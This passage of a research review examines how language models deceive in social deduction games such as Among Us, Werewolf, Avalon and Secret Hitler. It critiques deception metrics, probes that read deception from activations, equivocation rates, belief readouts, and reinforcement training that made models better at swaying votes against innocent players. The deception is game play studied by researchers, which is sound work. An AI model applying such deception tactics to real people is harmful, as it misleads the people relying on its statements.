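where n is the number of living crewmates who answered both times, b_before and b_after are a crewmate's probabilities that i is guilty, and the sum runs over those crewmates. A positive score means that the impostor left the meeting less suspected than before.

Suppose Red claims to have been in MedBay. Green's suspicion of Red falls from 20 to 10 percent and White's from 20 to 15 percent, but Yellow's rises from 40 to 70 percent because Yellow saw Red in Storage a moment later. The reductions in suspicion are 0.10, 0.05 and −0.30, so ΔS is −0.15/3, or −0.05, even though two of the three players now suspect Red less.

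In self-play, all 21 models had negative scores, ranging from −0.167 for Gemma 4 31B (Google, 2026) to −0.005 for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). The DeepSeek-R1 score is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Averages by size are below. Detection skill is 1 minus the mean squared error of the crewmates' probabilities, so a perfect score is 1.

| Models | Detection skill | Deceptive efficacy | Impostor wins |
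|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, 3–4 billion parameters | 0.797 | −0.050 | 36% |
| Open-weight, 8 billion | 0.788 | −0.031 | 35% |
| Open-weight, 26–70 billion | 0.831 | −0.099 | 17% |
| Cheaper commercial models | 0.833 | −0.082 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.839 | −0.096 | 23% |

Mirakhor concludes that larger models are better at detecting but no better at deceiving, and reports the same pattern for open-weight models in cross-play. The self-play figures alone can't show this, because a larger model's impostors face detectives played by the same model, so they could deceive much better and still score worse. Across the 21 models, detection skill and deceptive efficacy correlate at −0.75, as one would expect if the deception score depended heavily on the detectives' skill.

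The models' detection scores are also less impressive than they look. If crewmates knew only how many impostors there were and suspected everyone equally, they would score 0.81 to 0.84 at the start of a game with one impostor and 0.76 to 0.78 with two. The models averaged 0.87 and 0.88 in the two set-ups with one impostor, and 0.75 and 0.78 in the two set-ups with two impostors. Deaths change these baselines somewhat, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the models were moderately good at finding a lone impostor and hardly better than guessing at finding two. This is hard to reconcile with Mirakhor's statement that "detection is solved".

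### What impostor ratings measure

In cross-play, Mirakhor compared each model's deceptive efficacy with a rating based on how often it won as the impostor. The correlation was 0.22, and the data are compatible with values from −0.10 to 0.42. It was no stronger with either of two more sophisticated rating systems. For crewmates, the correlation between rating and detection skill was 0.81.

The best impostors were somewhat better at surviving and killing (a correlation of 0.47), as expected, since killing enough crewmates wins the game. The side a model played often mattered more than which model it was. In 26 of the 37 pairs of models that played each other on both sides, the crewmates won most games whichever model played them.

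The weak correlation doesn't hold in self-play, where impostors' win rates and deceptive efficacy correlate at 0.65. The thesis is clearly wrong to describe this relationship as essentially flat. But the correlation may not reflect skill at deception. If a model is bad at detection, its own impostors win more often and draw less suspicion, so the two numbers would rise together even if all the impostors lied equally well.

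This matters for the original Among Us sandbox, a text version of the game that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso released in 2025 and tested with 18 models. Each player has a private scratchpad, and impostors get no instruction to lie beyond the rules of the game. The main measure, Deception Elo, rates how well a model does as an impostor. In a post about the project, *among us a sandbox for agentic deception*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that frontier models win more because they are better at deceiving, not because they are better at detecting deception.

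This could be true, but if wins as an impostor barely correlate with changes in belief, a high Deception Elo might come from well-timed murders instead. Mirakhor's correlation means that ratings alone can't establish the claim, but it doesn't refute the claim, because the two studies use different software and mostly different models.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also found that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, are very good at detecting deception in the game. Perhaps the model still represents what really happened while it states a false version, and the probes detect this. They might also be responding to something simpler, like the impostor role itself.

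### Is a negative score a failure?

We should expect a negative deceptive efficacy score from any impostor facing sensible listeners, however good its lies are. The negative average scores of all 21 models therefore don't show that the models are unable to deceive.

In the first section's example, an opening accusation raises suspicion from 20 to 43 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to 11 percent. Guilty players open with an accusation 60 percent of the time, so the suspicion they face afterward averages

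0.6 × 43% + 0.4 × 11% ≈ 30%.

Their deceptive efficacy is about −0.10, near the lower end of what Mirakhor measured.

The same holds for any behavior. Let p be the suspicion before the discussion and q the suspicion after it. If the listeners know how guilty and innocent players tend to behave and apply Bayes' rule correctly, the average of q over all players is p. Guilty players produce incriminating evidence more often, so the average of q over guilty players is E[q²]/p. This is at least p, because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. An impostor's best possible average score against such listeners is therefore zero, which it gets by behaving indistinguishably from innocent players. It can average more than zero only if the listeners make mistakes.

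Positive scores are possible because real crewmates make mistakes, and a very good liar would presumably achieve them against weak detectives. The result therefore shows that no model reliably talked others out of suspecting it, but the lies may still have helped. A discussion brings out everyone's evidence, including the testimony of anyone who saw the impostor near the body. If that testimony alone would have raised suspicion by 30 points and the impostor's story limited the rise to 10, the score is −0.10 even though the story worked well.

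To tell these cases apart, we would need to know what would have happened if the impostor had said nothing. The software could save a game at the start of a meeting and play the meeting twice, once normally and once with a silent impostor. The difference in suspicion afterward would measure the effect of the lies much better. Mirakhor doesn't report such a comparison.

AmongUs-X also helps listeners detect lies. When a player claims to have been somewhere, the software checks the claim against its log and can add "LIE DETECTED" or "CONFIRMED" to a listener's prompt. The thesis doesn't make clear whether the flag depends only on what that listener saw. If it uses the complete log, the software flags false alibis that no real player could have recognized. Even if it uses only the listener's own observations, it does the hardest part of detection for them, which is comparing the alibi with what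 they remember, so an impostor can't take advantage of a listener's forgetfulness.

Mirakhor's evidence that the stated probabilities are accurate also has a problem. In cross-play, the probabilities appear almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when crewmates say 70 percent, they are right about 70 percent of the time. But only 2 to 6 percent of the players judged in that data are impostors, while under the rules at least 20 percent of the other living players must be. The data therefore evidently include something else. In self-play, the stated probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average, which is more than most of the efficacy scores. However, an error that stays the same throughout a meeting cancels out when one probability is subtracted from another.

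### Why being vague is easier

An impostor can avoid having to keep track of most of this by never saying anything definite. If Red says "I was somewhere near Storage", that could mean Storage, Admin or Electrical. It is true, so no witness can contradict it, and Red doesn't have to remember a false room at the next meeting.

Vagueness also helps when the statement is false. Suppose each room has a 30 percent chance of having had a witness who could contradict a false claim to have been there. A player who falsely names one room can then be contradicted 30 percent of the time. A player who falsely claims to have been in one of three rooms can be contradicted only if all three had a witness, which happens 2.7 percent of the time if the rooms are independent.

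But a vague statement doesn't clear anyone. Red's answer doesn't rule out that Red was in Electrical, where Blue died. Equivocation (misleading people through vague or noncommittal statements) should therefore be common among weak liars but rarely win games.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found roughly this in 1,100 text-based games of Among Us. Each game had four to eight players, all copies of Llama 3.2 (Meta, September 2024). A Gemini model classed 91.2 percent of the deceptive statements as equivocation, 2.2 percent as falsification and 0.7 percent as concealment, and couldn't classify the rest. A typical equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened".

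None of the three types predicted who won. Equivocation made up 93.4 percent of deceptive statements in winning games and 90.5 percent in losing ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Games with more ejections had more equivocation, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But these games also have more meetings, and therefore more statements of every kind, which may partly explain the increase.

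The 91.2 percent figure probably overstates how much the models were trying to mislead. In a separate analysis, 98 percent of all statements were directives, such as suggesting that everyone check Electrical next. A suggestion like that makes no claim about the speaker's whereabouts, so the speaker has nothing to keep track of, but it also isn't very deceptive. Milkowski and Weninger apparently applied the same labels to crewmates, who had no role to hide, so much of the equivocation could be the normal vagueness of a model that doesn't know what happened.

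The labels are only moderately reliable. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86 percent of a sample of 50 statements, but equivocation is so common that a program that always chose that label might have done about as well.

### Lies and actions in MineAmongUs

*Lies We Can See* cites the result about equivocation, but its own Minecraft games seem to show the opposite. In the 192 games with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba, April 2026), a judge model found 4,492 instances of verbal deception by impostors. About 92 percent were falsifications and only 1 percent were equivocations.

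Definitions explain some of the difference. MineAmongUs counts an accusation against an innocent player as a falsification, and these accusations are the largest group. It counts hedged statements as concealment, but adding them to the equivocations would bring the total to only 8 percent. Its models are also newer and had far better information about where everyone was. The better information fits the bookkeeping explanation, because a liar who knows where the witnesses are can risk being specific. But the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

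Specific lies didn't clearly help either. Across the 192 games, the number of fabricated alibis had no relationship with winning (a correlation of −0.02), and accusations against innocent players had a weak one (0.16). The strongest correlations were with checking for witnesses before a kill (0.43) and fleeing afterward (0.41). These correlations are partly automatic, because a player can only flee from a murder it has committed, and murders help it win. Still, checking for witnesses uses the same knowledge as a good alibi, and doing it before the kill leaves the player with less to explain later.

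Pretending to do a task works similarly. It gives a witness a false memory that will later support the impostor's story, without the impostor saying anything. Another 1,152 games compared 12 models, each playing against all the others and itself. Among the six models whose games the judge labeled, the three best impostors faked tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three worst. However, Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, January 2026), the second-best impostor, rarely faked tasks and relied on lies in meetings. Six models are also too few to establish much, and in the 192 games with only two models, faking tasks was almost unrelated to winning.

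Impostors won between 36.5 and 70.8 percent of their games, depending on the model. Models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. This suggests that these models are good at following the game in general, rather than especially good at deception.

Qwen3.5-9B was one of the two worst impostors, and its mistakes show how checking for witnesses can go wrong. In one game, it called off a kill because of two witnesses, Herobrine and Alex, who weren't in the game. Both are well-known Minecraft names, so they may have come from the model's training. In another game, it identified real witnesses correctly but kept choosing victims who had someone standing next to them.

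Playing more carefully can lower a model's win rate. When GPT-5-mini played the impostor with high reasoning effort, it won 21 percent of its games (5 of 24), down from 58 percent. It kept putting off kills while it waited for a moment without witnesses, and the crewmates used the time to finish their missions. Three of its five wins came when the game reached its time limit.

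## From beliefs to moves, and what outside help repairs

A player can understand the situation and still make the wrong move. GPT-5-mini's overcautious impostors in Minecraft did this, and so did GPT-4o-mini when it voted Banana too early despite the designer's hint.

A player can lose because it has bad beliefs or because it uses good beliefs badly, and win rates don't show which. To separate the two problems, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked inside three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, July 2024), Qwen3 32B (Alibaba, April 2025) and gpt-oss 20B (OpenAI, August 2025). They found both problems, but using beliefs badly did more damage in the games where they could measure it.

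### Reading a model's beliefs

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict some fact about the game, such as which card an opponent holds. Researchers find the weights using games in which they know the answer, then test the formula on other games. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in an easily extracted form, but not that the model uses it.

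Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's prediction the model's internal belief. They compared it with the stated belief, which is what the model answers when asked about the same fact in the same situation.

The experiments used three kinds of games. In the repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B for up to 30 rounds, and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds. In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each get one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The third game, Chameleon, has four players and is the only one with hidden roles. Players in the matrix games can't send messages, so mistakes in those games can't come from any special difficulty with lying.

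The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), an opponent's card, and the Chameleon's identity. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, since in the matrix games a probe learned from about 2,600 games labeled with the right answers, while the model had to answer without examples.

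The exception was the secret word in Chameleon, which the models named more accurately than the internal readout predicted it. Sobotka and colleagues judged that predicting the words directly would take a much more complicated probe, so for this readout they skipped training and measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word. The exception may therefore only show that the readout was poor.

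A probe could also be doing the inference itself from facts the model has copied from the prompt. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw game record. It estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, but that estimate is little more than an average of past moves. It did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium or which of two types the opponent was, so the models had evidently done some of that inference themselves.

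### Where the beliefs weaken

The internal beliefs were less accurate when they required several steps of inference. In the easiest version, the prompt described two types of opponent, for example one that plays A 28 percent of the time and one that plays it 63 percent. The model had to match the record to a type, and the probes for the larger models were right more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65 percent. In the third version, the types differed only in their payoffs, so the model first had to work out how each would play. Accuracy was no better and sometimes close to chance.

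A more flexible probe showed the same decline, so the simplicity of the linear probes probably doesn't explain it. The decline is a problem for a spy in Avalon, who has to infer what each player saw, what they concluded from it and how they will vote.

The beliefs also responded less and less to new evidence. Bayes' rule determines how far each observation should move them. With the two types above, each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the first type should be multiplied by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44. After seeing A once, a player who had thought the types equally likely should give the first type a 31 percent chance. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the actual updates and the correct ones. For internal beliefs, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of poker and Chameleon.

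The opponent's first and most recent moves were also much easier to recover from Llama's activations than the moves in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end. They didn't test this, but it would help a traitor who has to sabotage something halfway through a game.

### A good belief and a bad move

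Once a player has estimated what the opponent will do, choosing a move in a matrix game takes only arithmetic. Suppose playing A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while playing B earns 4 and 6 respectively. A player who thinks the opponent will play A 70 percent of the time should expect 6.2 points from A and 4.6 from B, and therefore play A.

Sobotka and colleagues calculated what the models would have earned by always making the best move given their internal beliefs. This beat the models' own play in about 95 percent of the matrix games, a figure that doesn't cover poker or Chameleon. The result sounds more dramatic than it is because it counts even tiny gains, such as those from making the better move with certainty instead of 99 percent of the time.

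Llama's play covered only 34 percent of the distance between random and perfect play. Acting on its internal beliefs about the opponent would have closed 96 percent of the remaining gap, so nearly all of the shortfall came from failing to use those beliefs when choosing moves.

However, some of this loss is unrelated to beliefs. If the payoffs are independent random numbers, then in half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does, and the player only has to read the table to find it. In a sample prompt from Sobotka and colleagues, B beats A by 5.4 points against one of the opponent's moves and by 3.5 against the other.

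The models also had a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best move, they often gave it a probability above 90 percent, but they were much less reliable when it was B. Swapping the order of the options didn't remove the bias, which followed the letter. The prompt also told the models to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't work out expected payoffs in writing.

Next, Sobotka and colleagues tried to change the models' beliefs directly by shifting the activations in the direction the probe had found. In the matrix games, this changed play in the expected way about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. It had roughly no effect on gpt-oss 20B in poker or on any model in Chameleon, although the Chameleon test relied on the same untrained readout as before.

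Writing the internal belief into the prompt had a much stronger effect on the models' moves and reduced the bias towards A, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. A model that can't turn a belief into a good move may need help choosing the move, which repeating the belief doesn't provide.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) and GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI, March 2026). The developers don't give outsiders access to these models' activations, so the tests cover only stated beliefs. GPT-5 and Sonnet could reason on a scratchpad before they answered, while GPT-5.4 mini answered directly.

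The two reasoning models stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every test. They also did better when the opponent's behavior depended on the color of the round, probably because they could use the extra evidence that had confused the other models. Their updates still drifted away from Bayes' rule, but more slowly, and the bias towards one letter mostly disappeared.

Following its own stated belief would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5 percent of games with two actions, but in 28.1 percent of games with three. Sobotka and colleagues give no payoff comparison for the two reasoning models, so it's unclear how much of this gap between belief and move they still have.

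The improvement suggests that much of the problem comes from answering without thinking first. This fits with Avalon, where GPT-5.1's spies passed early missions more often at higher reasoning effort. But neither result shows that more thinking would be enough in a game with many players and no table of payoffs.

### Written advice

A written strategy might help a model that has trouble finding good moves. He et al. tested this after their SocialGym tournament by having models write their own. GPT-5-mini played a game ten times against itself, read the transcripts and results, and wrote a playbook for it. In later matches, every player on one side read the playbook first, and the other side consisted of copies of GPT-5-mini without the playbook.

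For comparison, GPT-5-mini also wrote a playbook for each game from the rules alone, then criticized and revised it twice without playing. The table below shows how often the deceiving side won, with 60 games per entry.

| What the deceiving side read | Werewolves | Spyfall | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| Playbook from self-play | 67% | 32% | 37% |
| Playbook from the rules alone | 18% | 33% | 2% |

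The self-play playbook raised the werewolves' win rate from 37 to 67 percent but made almost no difference in the other two games. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the werewolves' win rate only about once in a thousand tries. Still, 67 percent may overstate the benefit. GPT-5-mini then revised the playbook three times, playing ten more games before each revision, and the werewolves won only 47, 55 and 50 percent of their games with the revised versions.

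The 2 percent result came from the playbook's advice that both Spies sabotage every mission they were on together, although a second sabotage card gains nothing and exposes them both. GPT-5-mini had the rules when it wrote this advice and failed to correct it in two rounds of criticism.

The same method produced bad advice for werewolves. Their playbook recommended votes meant to test people's reactions, such as "I'll vote X now to see who defends them". When the werewolves followed it, both announced such votes on the first day in 95 percent of games, and the villagers cast 82 percent of their votes against them. The advice was also bad for villagers, who voted for a werewolf 48 percent of the time with it and 68 percent without it.

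GPT-5-mini evidently can follow a written strategy, since its werewolves won from 18 to 67 percent of their games depending on which strategy they read. Coming up with a good strategy seems harder, and seeing how a plan turned out helps with that. The lessons didn't carry over to other games, though. Playbooks that drew on several games gave no clear benefit on average, and the self-play method gave Qwen3 32B a gain so small that it could be chance.

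### Supplying the beliefs

Another approach is to have a separate program keep track of who is probably guilty. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, did this for nine-player Werewolf, with DeepSeek's chat model in every role. For each player, the program keeps a probability for every role that every other player might have. After each claim, vote or death, it updates these by the rule

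new log-odds = old log-odds + w · d · c,

where w is the weight of that kind of event, d is the direction in which it points, and c is how credible the observer finds its source. If a half-credible player makes an accusation with w = 1 and d = 1, a suspicion of 30 percent rises to 41 percent. Gao and colleagues set the weights by hand.

When the players could see these probabilities, the good side won 39 percent of 200 games, up from 20.5 percent in games with the same random seeds but no probabilities. The witch, who can poison one player, also poisoned innocent players less often, 4 times with the probabilities compared with 22 times without them. She poisoned a werewolf 7 times in both cases.

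The players' actions matched the program's top suspect only 21 percent of the time. Pooling both sides lowers this figure, because a werewolf knows its partners, so they head its list of suspects, and it usually has no reason to attack them. When only the good side saw the probabilities, 37 percent of actions matched, which is still low for players who supposedly benefit from the list.

The other results make it harder to say why the good side improved. It won 25 percent of games when only the good side had the probabilities and 31 percent when only the werewolves had them. With 150 games each, the difference could easily be chance. But if better detection by the good side explained the whole gain, its win rate in the first case should be close to 39 percent. The werewolves may play worse when they see a list of suspects with their own partners at the top. The baseline may also be artificially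 weak, since its prompt kept the instructions about beliefs and left out only the beliefs. Gao and colleagues treat the cause as unresolved.

They also tried telling the players more firmly to follow the top suspect. The share of matching actions rose only from 25 to 28 percent, and the good side won 36 percent of games instead of 41. With 80 games per version, the lower win rate doesn't show that the instruction did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The program often had no clear top suspect, and a player told to follow a weak suspicion may do worse than one that uses its own judgment.

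Asking a model to write down its own beliefs can also help. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* tests this with small models on the good side of Werewolf. Qwen3-4B won 21 percent of its games with an ordinary prompt and 30 percent when it had to list its beliefs about everyone's role. It won 12 percent when it instead had to plan how to influence the others, and 34 percent when it had to do both. Planning how to persuade others presumably hurts a player who has picked the wrong suspect.

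### GRAIL

GRAIL, an agent for Avalon, goes further and takes both the beliefs and most of the decisions away from the language model. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) motivate it with a puzzle in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*. Two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a mission that fails, then Carol and Dave go on another that fails. Each pair must contain an evil player, so Eve, who went on neither mission, must be good. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to deduce this.

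GRAIL uses a factor graph, a network that links each player's unknown role to the rules and to the observed teams, votes and results. One link enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil. Others contain a small neural network trained on more than 100,000 online games to model how evil players tend to behave. A standard algorithm then searches for the most likely assignment of roles to players.

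The language model reads the chat and judges whether each player deserves more, less or the same suspicion. The program turns this into a starting probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, and keeps β close to zero early in the game, when talk is weak evidence. The language model also writes GRAIL's messages, but a fixed rule decides on teams. GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if every member is more likely to be good than evil.

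A good team of four GRAIL agents won 75 percent of its games, averaged over four kinds of opponents with 20 games each. A team using the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, did about as well, winning 71 percent, but GRAIL produced less than a tenth as much text. GRAIL also didn't need a large model. It still won 75 percent of 40 games when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the messages and the graph didn't use the model's reading of the chat.

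GRAIL also did well with people. Three GRAIL agents and a human teammate won 67 percent of 15 games against two human opponents. When OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025) replaced GRAIL, the good side won 27 percent of another 15 games. With so few games, the difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.054).

These results show that a one-sentence rule can be enough for an honest player in this version of Avalon once it has good beliefs. They don't show that a small model can turn beliefs into moves, because GRAIL doesn't use the model for that step. Gao and colleagues' players had to choose their own moves, which may be why their beliefs and actions so often disagreed.

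The deceiver has no such rule. GRAIL plays only the good side, in games without Merlin, and an evil player already knows the roles that the graph infers. An evil player instead needs to estimate what the others believe about it. Rahimirad and colleagues leave this for future work, but the same graph might help. An evil agent could run it from each opponent's point of view to estimate how much more suspicious that opponent would be after a failed mission. The agent would still have to decide whether the sabotage was worth it, which depends on the score, the remaining teams and what its partner is likely to do.

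### Training small models

Developers can train a small model on the game instead of adding software around it. *MINDGAMES (2026)* describes a contest at the 2025 NeurIPS conference that drew 944 agents from 76 teams and had a division for open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. One of the contest's four games was Secret Mafia, a six-player version of Mafia. Two of the top three small agents in that game had extra training on game transcripts.

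One team's results show why training matters. Adding a memory and deduction module lowered its agent's win rate from 25 to 16.7 percent, but after the team trained the model on examples from a stronger one, the same design won 45 percent of its games. Another team found that a memory module made an 8-billion-parameter model play worse. The structured memory in AmongUs-X helped untrained models, but it came with a program that checked the models' statements.

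Most of the reported gains were for the honest side. One team raised its villagers' win rate from 16 to 60 percent, while its mafiosi won 88 to 96 percent of their games throughout. Several teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as mafiosi. The villagers were evidently weak enough for a mafioso to win without outright lies.

The Secret Mafia rankings are poor evidence of skill. Half the games in the final stage contained at least one error, such as an illegal move or an attempt to protect a dead player. An agent could rise in the rankings by staying in the game while its opponents made mistakes.

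Reinforcement learning trains the model more directly. The model plays many games, and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* finds that rewarding only wins is unreliable for small models. In Werewolf, the win rate reached 88 percent during training but ended at 38 percent. In Avalon, it rose from 23 to 39 percent after staying low for most of the training. The final result of a game gives very little information about which of the many messages and votes caused it.

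Narrower rewards worked better. When the researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for identifying each player's team from a partial Avalon transcript, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 percent. In six-player Werewolf, they trained a whole side at once, rewarding it for identifying roles and moving the group's votes in a useful direction. That side's win rate rose from about 25 percent to nearly 100. But the opposing side apparently didn't learn, so the trained side may have found weaknesses that a better opponent wouldn't have.

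Model size still limits what training can do. *One Model, All Roles* (2026), which also trained models on Werewolf, found that very small models often lose track of long conversations or start repeating what other players have said.

Training can improve deception too, at least when only one vote matters. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf does. The researchers rewarded models in this role for getting the others to vote for an innocent player of the Minion's choice. The chosen player's share of the votes rose by 29 percentage points for DeepSeek-7B and 12 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2 to 6 for the other three models. Four separate runs with Qwen2.5-7B gave increases of between 7 and 26 points, so the ranking of the models could easily change.

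The game has only one vote, so these Minions learned to accuse someone convincingly without having to choose when to betray anyone. Avalon's Minion does have to choose, and the researchers saw no sustained improvement when they trained a model in that role with a reward for winning. Of the four Avalon roles they trained separately, only the Assassin, the spy who guesses at Merlin's identity, clearly improved. It learned to agree briefly with whatever the others said during the missions and save its effort for the final guess.

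## Board games that demand everything at once

A model that trains as Avalon's Assassin can focus on a single guess. In most board-style games, a deceiver has to hide which side it is on, choose when to act, keep its story consistent and work with secret partners, all at once. Language models from 2024 and early 2025 could hide their side but were much worse at the rest. By autumn 2026, the best models could carry out a plan in which one of them volunteered to die so that the other players would trust its partner.

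### Blaming the cards

In five-player Secret Hitler, three players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is Hitler. The Fascist and Hitler know each other's roles. Each round, a President nominates a Chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the President draws three policy cards, secretly discards one and hands the other two to the Chancellor, who enacts one. The Liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. The fascist side wins by enacting six fascist policies, or if the players elect Hitler as Chancellor after three fascist policies have passed.

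The deck has 11 fascist cards and only 6 liberal ones, so honest players often have bad luck. Suppose a Fascist President draws two fascist cards and a liberal one, then discards the liberal card. This leaves a Liberal Chancellor with two fascist cards and no choice. The President then claims to have drawn three fascist cards, a hand that comes up in 24 percent of draws from a full deck.

The Chancellor can't disprove this. Two of the other four players are on the fascist side, so the Chancellor's suspicion of the President starts at 50 percent. An honest President passes on two fascist cards only after drawing three. A Fascist who discards a liberal card whenever possible does so after drawing either two or three, which happens in 73 percent of draws. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion rises to 75 percent. That's serious but not proof, whereas a failed mission in Avalon proves that there was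 a spy on the team.

But the excuse becomes less believable as more Presidents use it. The deck has only 11 fascist cards, so if four Presidents each claim to have drawn three before a reshuffle, at least one is lying. The Fascist therefore has to keep track of everyone's claims and decide when to use the lie. Passing on the liberal card gives the Liberals one of the five policies they need, but it makes the President look honest, which could matter more once electing Hitler would end the game.

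### Same team, different jobs

Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, had five open-weight models play at least 100 five-player games each. The models date from December 2024 to April 2025. The work began as a November 2025 master's thesis, *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust* (Bauer, 2025).

The other four players in each game were scripted. They kept a reputation score for everyone, updated it based on actions such as enacted policies, and cooperated more readily with players who had better reputations. A language model wrote their chat messages but didn't make their decisions.

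The table shows how often the fascist side won. In the last column, the model played a Liberal and scripted players played both fascist roles.

| Model | Model as Fascist | Model as Hitler | Scripted pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 24% | 80% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 33% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 48% | 86% | 50% |
| R1 Distill 70B (DeepSeek) | 59% | 97% | 50% |

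The Fascist and Hitler win and lose together, so the first two columns differ only in the model's role. Hitler mostly has to survive and seem trustworthy until someone nominates them. Bauer points out that the best way to do this is to act like an unusually agreeable Liberal, and that language models have learned to be agreeable. The Fascist has to get bad policies enacted, explain them, and steer votes towards Hitler.

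All five models did much better as Hitler, by 38 to 55 percentage points. In 100 games, a player gets each of these roles only about 20 times, so the individual percentages are rough, but five gaps this large in the same direction are not luck. Among results from full board games, this is the closest match to the contrast between Carrot-Parsnip and Apple-Banana.

The scripted pair is a rough baseline, although it faced a slightly different set of Liberals. Four of the five models won less often as the Fascist than the scripted pair did, and DeepSeek's model won more often.

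It's much less clear that the models were good at deceiving anyone as Hitler. The scripted players apparently judge others by their actions rather than their messages, so a Hitler who votes yes and enacts liberal policies will earn a high reputation with them even if its messages are full of slips. In Bauer's sample of human games, the players who drew Hitler won only 55 percent of the time, so the models' win rates of 80 to 97 percent probably depend as much on the scripted players as on the models' own skill.

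### Three measures of deception

Bauer also proposes three measures that don't depend on who wins.

Role identification accuracy is the share of a player's private guesses about the other players' roles that are correct. As Liberals, the models scored between 14 percent (Gemma 3 12B) and 44 percent (R1 Distill). Bauer compares this with 37.5 percent for random guesses in the right proportions. A player who called everyone a Liberal would score 50 percent, more than any model did, because two of the other four players are Liberals. The scores are low partly because "unknown" counts as a wrong answer, even in the first round, when it's the sensible answer.

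The deception retention rate is how often an observer fails to identify a hidden player's role. The observer, Llama 3.3 70B, read what the player had said and done so far, and an answer of "unknown" counted as successful deception. The rate fell as the games went on. Some decline is unavoidable, since even a skilled deceiver produces more evidence over time.

The two reasoning models, Qwen3 32B and R1 Distill, were worse at hiding their roles than the other models, but R1 Distill won most often in both fascist roles. R1 Distill could hide its role poorly and still win if the observer read the messages that gave it away and the scripted players ignored them.

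The game state impact rate measures how much a player's side gains, on a scale from −1 to 1, in rounds when that player is in government. In the detailed figures, three of the five models have slightly positive scores as the Fascist, and four of the five have negative scores as Hitler. Bauer nevertheless writes in summary that models playing as Fascists consistently had a negative impact.

A model can play Hitler well and still get a negative score. Gemma 3 12B scored −0.058 as Hitler, the worst of the five, but won 80 percent of those games. A Hitler who enacts liberal policies to earn trust helps the Liberals in every round until the election that wins the game. A measure that scores each round separately will therefore penalize delayed sabotage, even when it works.

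### Leaks, memory and step-by-step reasoning

Some of the models' disclosures were accidents in which parts of a reasoning model's private thoughts ended up in the public chat. This happened either because the message included the reasoning by mistake or because the model ran out of space before it reached the marker that ends the reasoning. Bauer gives one example each from R1 Distill and Qwen3 32B but doesn't count the leaks.

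These accidents, in which a model's private notes appear in the chat, are poor evidence about its skill at deception. The model may have had a good lie ready, and better software would fix the problem. By contrast, the Sonnet 4.5 player that gave away its secret in an earlier game of Secret Hitler meant to send the message.

Bauer then tested whether extra help in the prompt improves Llama 3.3 70B's play. With step-by-step reasoning, the model writes a short chain of thoughts before each action. With memory, it can read its earlier reflections and choices. These are its win rates, based on a little over 100 games per row.

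| Added help | As Liberal | As Fascist | As Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 55% | 88% |
| Memory | 45% | 56% | 91% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| Both | 51% | 36% | 82% |
| Excerpts from a strategy guide | 49% | 35% | 87% |
| Advice for its role | 43% | 54% | 76% |
| Everything | 40% | 44% | 80% |

Memory made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning and the strategy guide both seem to have hurt the Fascist badly. Each row covers only about 20 games as the Fascist, so any one of these drops could be partly chance, but three of the six versions lost about 20 points.

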